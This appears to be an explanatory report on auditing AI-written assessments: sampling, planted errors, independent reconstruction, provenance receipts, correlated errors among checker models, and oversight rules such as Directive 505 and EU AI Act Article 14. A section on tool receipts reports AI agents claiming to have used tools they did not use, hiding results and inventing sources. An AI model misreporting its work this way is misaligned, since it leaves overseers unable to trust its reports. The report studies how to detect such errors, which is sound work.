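An inference, such as concluding from what a neighbour saw that a levee is leaking, is harder to judge than an invented phone call because someone may have good reason to draw it. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses a prompt that has a model check separately for ten kinds of error, including unsupported inferences and lost qualifiers, which make a tentative claim definite. Giving unsupported inferences their own category at least lets an agency count them.

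People also overstate certainty when they summarize. Fox and colleagues compared clinicians' notes with recordings of the consultations and found that uncertain remarks had become firm. In one case, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. An auditor who uses a human-written summary as the answer key may therefore copy its errors into the audit.

### When the checker shares the writer's mistakes

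A second check is less useful when its errors correlate with those in the original assessment. Kim and colleagues found that models' errors were more correlated when the models came from the same developer or had the same underlying architecture. They also found that shared errors increase with capability, a finding that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) supports.

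In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested different reviewers on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by one model and each containing five planted errors. Two reviews by that model, each in a fresh session, together found 42.7 percent of the errors. One review by that model and one by another company's model together found 56.7 percent. This was not reliably better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from the outside model being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models.

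Song found little difference when a model reviewed its own text in a fresh session. On a score that combines errors found with false alarms, the model got 28.6 percent in a new session and 27.1 percent in the session where it had written the text. Anchan and Sen's model of handoffs predicts that a fresh start helps. Song's result is weak evidence against a large effect, because the fresh reviewer also lacked the original request.

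Using a different type of model does not guarantee an independent check. Some recent checkers are "decision models", which answer closed questions with a probability instead of writing text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one such model. In up to 28 percent of the comparisons in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), counting every judge's vote as separate evidence made one system look reliably better than another when a test that allowed for shared errors did not.

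Agreement between models is still useful evidence. When GauntletScore's two cheaper models were both confident that a document supported a claim, they were right 98.7 percent of the time. But such agreement settled only a fifth of the claims, presumably the easier ones.

A checker's access to the source matters more than its price. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), using checkers that cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest one did not make up for a missing source. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, similarly reports that leading models did poorly even with web search, and that carefully chosen evidence helped them more than extra reasoning ability. An agency with a limited budget should give a cheap checker the whole log before it pays for an expensive one that reads only the assessment.

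### What a clean sample proves

An office that cannot check every claim may check a random sample. If a share p of all claims is false, the chance of finding no errors among n random claims is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read about an operation with no recorded complications. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, applies it to proofreading. If a proofreader finds no typos in 20 pages, up to 15 percent of pages could still have one.

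If a checker examines 30 claims and finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take 300 claims with no errors. The checker must choose the claims at random, because people tend to pick ones that are easy to look up. Errors often cluster within an assessment, so a checker learns more about a tool by checking one claim from each of 30 assessments than by checking 30 claims from a single assessment.

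The rule applies to a large pool, such as all the claims a tool makes in a month. If a page has only 40 claims and a random sample of 30 contains no false ones, just ten remain unchecked. The auditor can then rule out three or more false claims on the page with 95 percent confidence, but cannot rule out two.

Random sampling can easily miss a decisive claim. If a manager checks ten of 40 claims at random, the sample has a 25 percent chance of including the one about the residents moving upstairs. If three claims are decisive, the chance of including all of them is about 1 percent. A low average error rate can also hide a high rate among the claims that matter, for example if the tool copies gauge readings perfectly but often gets people's movements wrong. Managers can use sampling to judge the tool over time, but they need to check the decisive claims in every assessment.

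### Planted errors

Sampling measures what the tool gets wrong. To measure what the reviewers miss, an office can plant known errors in a text and count how many they find. Software engineers call this seeding, and McConnell (1997) gives the formula:

estimated real errors = real errors found × (errors planted ÷ planted errors found)

Suppose an office plants 10 errors in a set of old assessments. Reviewers find 6 of them, or 60 percent, along with 9 real errors. If they find real errors at the same rate, the set had 9 / 0.6 = 15 real errors, and 6 remain undetected.

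This estimate depends on planted and real errors being equally easy to find. If the planted ones are crude, such as a river level of 310 metres, reviewers may catch 60 percent of them but only 30 percent of the real ones. If they found 9 real errors, the text would then have contained 30, and 21 would remain. McConnell advises planting errors of every severity across the whole product. In situation reports, these would include lost qualifiers and deleted facts as well as false statements.

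Ten planted errors are also too few for a precise estimate. Finding 6 of 10 is compatible with a true catch rate of about 26 to 88 percent, which puts the number of real errors between 10 and 34. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) shows how to calculate proper limits.

A related method estimates the total number of errors without planting any. Two reviewers work separately, and the office multiplies the numbers of errors they each found, then divides by the number they both found. If one finds 8, the other finds 6, and 4 errors are on both lists, the estimated total is 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12. Together they have found 10, so an estimated 2 remain. The method assumes that one reviewer's finding an error does not change the other's chance of finding it. It also assumes that all errors are equally hard to find, which Cook considers its most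 doubtful assumption. If both reviewers lack the log, neither can find the missing reservoir notice, and the estimate will be too low.

These methods have a long history in software, but *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* notes that few studies have compared the predicted number of remaining errors with the actual number. The doctors' experiment was in effect a seeding test, and it showed that even four planted errors can reveal a lot. An office should run such tests on old assessments or in exercises, because somebody may act on a false statement planted in a live assessment.

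### Reconstruction by someone who has not seen the draft

Anyone who reads the flood report first will start with its version of events. A colleague who has only the log and the manager's question has to form a separate view, which has some of the benefit of making a judgement before seeing the machine's. The manager then compares the colleague's view with the report. The reservoir notice would probably stand out to someone asking what could make waiting until 09:00 dangerous.

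The closest test of this among the studies here used software. After their model judges failed to detect omissions, Fox and colleagues changed the task. One model listed the facts in the consultation without seeing the note, and another checked whether each fact was in the note. This system detected 24.6 percent of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of complete notes. A single long prompt with the same procedure detected 36.9 percent and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent. On ten notes where the system disagreed with the best ordinary judge, a doctor who co-wrote the paper sided with the system every time.

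Both versions still missed more than 60 percent of the faulty notes. In a separate check, the software recovered 646 of the 650 facts that people had written into invented consultations, so listing the facts does not seem to have been the main problem. Omissions were hardest to detect when the note still mentioned the same fact elsewhere.

The reviewers also have to agree on what is important. Two models that graded the importance of the same facts agreed hardly more than chance, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). With written criteria, kappa was 0.66, though for a different pair of models. Before a reconstruction, an emergency manager could write down that anything affecting the river, the road or the residents in the next three hours counts as important.

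A full reconstruction takes about as long as writing the assessment by hand, so it's practical only when a decision is grave and there are hours to spare. A reconstruction limited to a single question might take a colleague ten minutes.

### Structured techniques

Intelligence services teach a structured technique called a key assumptions check, in which analysts list what has to be true for their conclusion to hold and ask how they know it. Waiting until 09:00 assumes the river will not rise much before then. Nothing in the flood report supports that assumption, and looking for support would lead the manager to the reservoir notice.

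This gives a reason to expect the technique to help but does not test it. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* reviewed a limited sample of publications and found that those using structured techniques considered a wider range of outcomes. Analysts who choose these techniques may be more thorough anyway, and RAND proposed controlled experiments. *GroundWork* (2026) presents a tool that displays competing claims with their supporting arguments. It relies on example scenarios and expert feedback and does not measure accuracy.

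Analysis of competing hypotheses, a better-known technique, gave disappointing results in a controlled test. The analyst makes a table of explanations and evidence and rates how well each item of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 to 2. Only the negative ratings count towards the final score, so an explanation rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 loses to one rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, although the evidence for the first is much stronger.

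Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to use either the analysis of competing hypotheses or any approach they liked. The analysts estimated the probability that a detained man belonged to each of four tribes, using 12 clues and figures for how common each clue was in each tribe. Those who used the technique were better at judging which clues were useful, but their estimates were slightly less accurate.

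Adjusting and averaging the analysts' probabilities helped more. Mandel and colleagues first made each analyst's probabilities consistent with one another, then averaged them across analysts. Together, these steps cut the average error by 61 percent. As a simple example of the first step, suppose an analyst assessing the dam gives 60 percent to a leak, 40 to an outlet test and 20 to spray. These add up to 120 instead of 100, so each is divided by 1.2 to give 50, 33 and 17. However, all the evidence in the experiment was true by design, so it did not test how well either method works when a clue is invented.

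### A record beside each claim

Most of the audit is finding out where claims came from. If every claim came with a record of its source, the auditor could skip much of that work. For East Road, the record might be: "Bus driver by phone, 05:25. Police message of 05:35 repeats this. Nobody has checked." That fits on a slide, and the next reader can see that the claim has only one source.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes an automated auditing system called NabaOS. Each time an AI agent uses a tool, such as a search, the system writes a receipt with an identification number, the number of results and the facts returned. It then compares the agent's statements with the receipts.

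| Error in the agent's output | Detected with receipts | Detected by comparing repeated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to have used a tool it did not use | 94.2% | 38% |
| Reports finding nothing when there were results | 91.3% | 35% |
| States a fact that differs from the result | 89.1% | 41% |
| Gives a wrong count | 87.6% | 52% |
| Presents an inference as a fact | 82.3% | 55% |
| Invents an outside source | 78.4% | 48% |

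Receipts work best when software can compare them mechanically with what the agent wrote. If the agent writes that nobody has reported damage but the receipt lists three results, the software can detect the contradiction without understanding either. Inferences are harder to check because the agent has to label them itself. If a field report would not open, a receipt could also help by recording the failed attempt, even if the agent did not mention it.

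The figures measure detection by software while the records are still attached. They don't show whether a briefer who shortens the text will keep the records. A record can also be wrong if someone fills it in from memory, and even a complete one cannot establish that the driver identified the right road.

### Choosing among the methods

The times below are rough estimates, because most of the studies did not measure how long an audit takes.

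| Method | What it finds | What it misses | Time for one page | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing decisive claims by hand | Fabrications, lost qualifiers, repeated sources | Omissions, errors in the sources | 5 to 20 minutes | Moderate: rereading sources reduced distortion in a human chain |
| Automated claim-level check | Many unsupported statements | About a quarter of them, and most omissions | Seconds to minutes | Strong for single documents; little on conflicting sources |
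| Random sample of 30 claims | A tool's overall error rate | Any claim outside the sample | An hour or more | Strong: follows from probability if the sample is random |
| Planted errors | The share of errors that reviewers catch | Errors unlike the planted ones | Hours, in advance | Moderate: sound formula, few checks of its predictions |
| Independent reconstruction | Omissions, misleading emphasis | Facts missing from the sources | 10 minutes for one question, hours for a whole page | Limited: software caught 25 to 37 percent of notes with omissions |
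| Key assumptions check | Unstated assumptions | False facts that fit the assumptions | 10 to 30 minutes | Weak: indirect evidence about accuracy |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | Neglected explanations | Invented evidence | An hour or more | One controlled test of 50 analysts found no gain in accuracy |
| Provenance records | Missing or repeated sources, false claims about searches | Errors in the original observation | Little, if made as the text is written | Moderate for software receipts; untested there across human handoffs |

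Tracing decisive claims and searching for omissions work best together for a single urgent assessment, because tracing finds unsupported claims and searching finds missing information. An automatic check takes little enough effort to run as well, provided that staff do not treat a pass as proof that the assessment is correct. Checking samples of assessments and planting errors are better suited to the weeks between emergencies, when an agency can find out how far to trust its tool and its reviewers.

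### When the decision is minutes away

A manager with five minutes cannot complete all six steps for every claim. A shorter version keeps the parts that could change the decision:

1. Write down up to three decisive claims.
2. Phone the person closest to each one, or open the original entry if nobody answers. Ask what they saw themselves and when.
3. If the assessment mentions several reports, find out whether they come from the same person.
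4. Search the sources for anything that will change before the action takes effect.
5. Start whatever is easy to undo, and pass on every unchecked claim with the words "not checked".

In the flood, the manager would send the buses towards the care home straight away, since they can always turn back. A colleague would search the log for "river" and "water" while the manager phoned the home. If nobody answered, the manager should assume the residents were still on the ground floor, because wrongly assuming they had moved could lead to deaths, whereas an unnecessary trip would only waste time.

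The search is the weakest part. It would miss the reservoir notice if the operator had written only "gates open 07:00", so an agency might prepare a list of search words for each hazard. The agency could test the list, and the staff who use it, by giving the staff five minutes to check a summary with planted errors against an old log.

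## Rules on checking, disclosure and records

Nobody has to audit an assessment unless a law, a directive or an employer requires it. Most rules for finished analysis are older than language models and apply whether a person or a machine wrote the draft. The rules written for AI are newer, and many are only advice.

### US intelligence directives

Directive 203 governs finished analysis in all US intelligence agencies. Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), as the directive is titled, analysts have to describe the quality of their sources, separate reported information from their own judgements, consider other explanations and give reasons for their uncertainty. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies.)

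The directive also defines probability terms. "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent, so a model that replaces one with the other changes the estimate. Analysts may not put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, to avoid confusion. A summariser that joins "The dam will likely fail" and "We have low confidence in this judgement" into one sentence breaks that rule, even if it keeps every qualifier.

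Directive 203 relies on Directive 206 for its sourcing standards. These include a standard way to describe a source, covering its access, its possible bias and the age of its information. They also include source summary statements, which explain which sources matter most to the key judgements. Such a statement could have shown ministers and presidents that the claim about Iraq's mobile laboratories rested almost entirely on one man, but ODNI only encourages analysts to write them. According to ExecutiveGov, a December 2024 standard covers citations of public and commercial information, including AI-backed services.

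The agencies' policy on AI is Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration. It makes staff accountable for any analysis they derive from AI and allows them to reject the AI's findings. Agencies must tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when their AI produced or substantially influenced the data, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent this. They must also audit their AI periodically and keep its outputs traceable to its inputs as far as practicable. Free public tools that staff use on the same terms as everyone else are mostly exempt.

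ODNI later amended Directive 505 to reflect the Trump administration's orders on diversity programmes. The Federation of American Scientists' index, *Intelligence Community Directives*, lists the directive without marking it as withdrawn. However, the latest date in the index is March 2025, so the listing is weak evidence that the directive is still in force in late 2026.

| Step in a machine-assisted draft | What the directives require | What they leave open |
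|---|---|---|
| The tool searches for sources | Use all relevant information and identify critical gaps | How to find out what the search missed |
| The model summarises them | Describe source quality; keep outputs traceable where practicable | Whether anyone compares each claim with its source |
| The analyst reaches a judgement | Use standard terms for likelihood; assess alternatives | Whether to think of alternatives before reading the draft |
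| The agency sends out the report | Disclose a substantial use of AI, with exceptions | Which sentences the model wrote |
| A briefer presents it | No separate rule for briefings | Whether qualifiers and source notes have to survive |

The disclosure rule will become less informative as AI use spreads. If nearly every report carries the same watermark, a minister cannot use it to decide which reports to question.

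The Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, called for an update to Directive 203 to make clear who is responsible for an analysis written with the help of AI. Directive 505 assigns that responsibility to staff. This lets an agency assign blame for an error but does not make the error easier to find.

### Military principles

The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI require military systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, and make personnel responsible for using appropriate judgement. Schuler reports CNN's finding that military and intelligence organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. These accounts are compatible because a system can keep a perfect record of its inputs even if nobody has told the analyst to check it before passing on a claim.

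A common standard would be most useful when a report moves between commands. Without one, the people planning to board the Chinese ship could not assume that anyone had checked the claim about its cargo against the intelligence. It is unclear whether Directive 505 required the analyst behind that claim to disclose the chatbot's role, because the directive covers the intelligence agencies and the analyst worked for a military command.

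A missile warning and a year-long study might need different checking procedures, but every command could at least mark which decisive claims someone has checked against the sources. The need for this will probably grow, because the AI strategy that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in January 2026 extends AI decision support from campaign planning to "kill chain execution".

### British police and safety advisory groups

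In September 2026 the police inspectorate recommended that the College of Policing update its guidance on managing intelligence to cover AI. Chief constables would have to run robust quality checks on AI-assisted intelligence products and risk assessments. Police Professional reports that the inspectorate also wants the UK Resilience Academy to issue new guidance for safety advisory groups by the end of the year. Under that guidance, event organisers and group members should declare where they have used AI and always have a person verify its output.

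None of this is binding yet. The inspectorate, HMICFRS, says it has no power to order changes: "Recommendations are not orders." Police and crime commissioners must publish comments on its reports within 56 days, so comments on this one were due by about the end of October. No national response to the AI recommendations seems to have appeared. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened a wider inquiry into police technology on 25 November, which is still under way (*New inquiry*, 2026).

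West Midlands Police has barred AI from similar intelligence work. Earlier, in June, police in England and Wales paused using AI in court statements over concerns about accuracy, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026). A ban is simple but relies on staff to comply, and the Copilot search in Birmingham was apparently already unauthorised. A duty to declare AI use has the same weakness, since it relies on the person who used the tool to report it.

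Checks that apply only to AI-assisted products would also miss errors that people make without a machine. Some of the force's most damaging claims may have come from the unrecorded call with Dutch police. Jacques reports that poor record keeping was among the chief inspector's concerns about the force. A rule that every claim in a risk report must carry its source and date would have covered both the call and the Copilot search, without anyone first having to decide whether the report counted as AI-assisted.

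### Banks and their models

US regulators advise banks on how to check their models, such as formulas that predict which borrowers will default. From 2011 the main guidance was a letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

The new guidance does not cover language-model text. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. The guidance therefore covers a formula that scores a borrower but not a chatbot's memo about the same borrower. It is not enforceable even for the formula, although regulators can act against unsafe practices.

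For everything outside the guidance, banks have to choose their own controls. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that she expected other risk-management practices to support the use of generative AI, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that regulators would ask for information about how banks use it. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

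The exclusion is unfortunate because the guidance describes a useful reviewer well. Under "effective challenge", it recommends critical analysis by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. It also recommends that banks consider risks that several models share because they rely on the same data or assumptions. Both ideas would suit a committee that receives three machine-written memos based on one news story.

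In November the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that uses the administration's new name for AI. The framework creates no expectations for banks, according to a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Examiners may look for stronger controls where a failure would have worse consequences. Earlier, in September, state regulators, who supervise about 79 percent of US banks, received their own questions and risk tiers, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

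As an example, the OCC suggests that a simple program with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. That makes sense for a single step, but an internal draft can become a memo that leads a committee to drop a supplier. A bank that rates the drafting tool only by what it does directly will underestimate its risk. Rating it by the decision at the end of the chain would better fit the framework's emphasis on consequences.

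The OCC prepared the framework with AI and disclosed this in a footnote, adding that a human had "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. The disclosure is commendable, but an examiner cannot tell from it whether the reviewer compared any statement with a source.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

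The Act's list of high-risk uses includes scoring people's creditworthiness, classifying emergency calls and dispatching emergency services. A tool that ranked the 21:40 call about the dam would probably count as high-risk. A tool that summarised the log for the duty officer might not, because the list does not include situation reports and the Act exempts some preparatory tasks. A memo about a supplier's finances would usually fall outside the list too. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so intelligence analysts would gain little from it.

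Under the original Act, Article 14 was to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as December 2027 for the listed uses, so a buyer should confirm the current date before relying on the article. Britain is outside the EU and has no single body that coordinates AI regulation. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) called Britain's legal landscape "patchy and confused".

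When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other features, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible for police and border control. Two reviews may catch more mistakes than one, but two people looking at the same blurred photograph can easily make the same error.

### What a human reviewer can do

Organisations often respond to worries about AI by promising a "human in the loop", a person who reviews the machine's output before it takes effect. That person can catch a false claim only if they have access to the sources and time to read them, and can prevent harm only if they have the power to stop or change the decision.

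| Rule | Access to sources | Power | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 505 | Outputs traceable to inputs where practicable | Staff can reject AI findings | Binding on agencies, which can waive some safeguards |
| Pentagon principles | Traceable systems | Personnel use their judgement | No common verification standard |
| HMICFRS recommendations on AI | Not specified | Not specified | Advice |
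| US bank guidance of 2026 | Critical analysis by independent experts | Reviewers have enough standing to bring about changes | Advice that excludes generative AI |
| Article 14 | Overseers can interpret the output | Overseers can disregard the output and stop the system | Law for high-risk systems |

None of these rules sets a minimum review time. Power over a machine's output also does not give a reviewer power over the decision. An analyst who rejects "engineer on site" can correct the page but cannot halt an evacuation that the county executive has already ordered.

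The British call for human verification comes closest to a rule that an office could satisfy with a signature, at least until the new guidance defines what verification involves. A signature lets an investigator later ask the signatory what happened, but it can also place the blame on someone who had four minutes and no log. The experiment with airline pilots showed that accountability does not reliably prevent errors.

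A more demanding rule could still be short. It might require the reviewer to record which decisive claims they compared with which original entries, and to name someone who can suspend the decision if a claim fails that check. If the record were blank, the next reader would at least know that nobody had done the check.

### Verification and delay

Strict verification can do harm when a decision is urgent. The Cipher Brief cites the view of Sherman Kent, a veteran of US wartime intelligence, that analysis is useless if it arrives too late. Directive 203 requires analysis to reach its readers in time for them to act, and lets agencies adapt the standards to the time available.

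Suppose a county forbids any evacuation until someone has confirmed the report of a leak. Half of such reports are true, an unnecessary evacuation costs $500,000, and confirmation catches 90 percent of false reports. The rule saves an average of 0.5 × 0.9 × $500,000, or $225,000, per report. But it also delays evacuation when the leak is real, and if that delay does more than $450,000 of harm per real leak on average, the rule costs more than it saves. US agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so a delay that adds a 5 percent chance of one death does more than $500,000 of harm, which exceeds that threshold.

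A cargo ship is slow, so there is more time to check an assessment before boarding one than before ordering an evacuation, and boarding the wrong ship could do far more harm than an unnecessary evacuation. A sensible rule would therefore base the strictness of each check on how much harm a mistake and a delay would each do, instead of requiring the same check for every assessment.

The Federal Reserve guidance offers a possible compromise for urgent cases. If a bank may need to use a model before it has finished validating it, the bank should tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. An emergency rule could similarly let the county executive act on an unconfirmed report, provided that it is still marked as unconfirmed on the slide and someone keeps trying to reach the engineer.

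### Evidence that rules reduce errors

No published study appears to have measured whether any of these rules reduced false claims in assessments. Directive 203 requires each US agency to regularly evaluate its reports against the standards and send ODNI an annual account, which could provide some of the evidence. But an evaluator can rate a report highly for describing its sources without checking whether its claims were true. In the flight-simulator experiments, an order to verify the automated aid's instructions did not reliably reduce errors.

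British police officers are supposed to treat a facial recognition match as intelligence and make further enquiries before they act on it. In November 2026 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, reported that some investigators did not know this, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on a Guardian article. Some did not always make enough enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. The rule may still have prevented other mistakes, but nobody can tell how many without comparable cases from before it existed.
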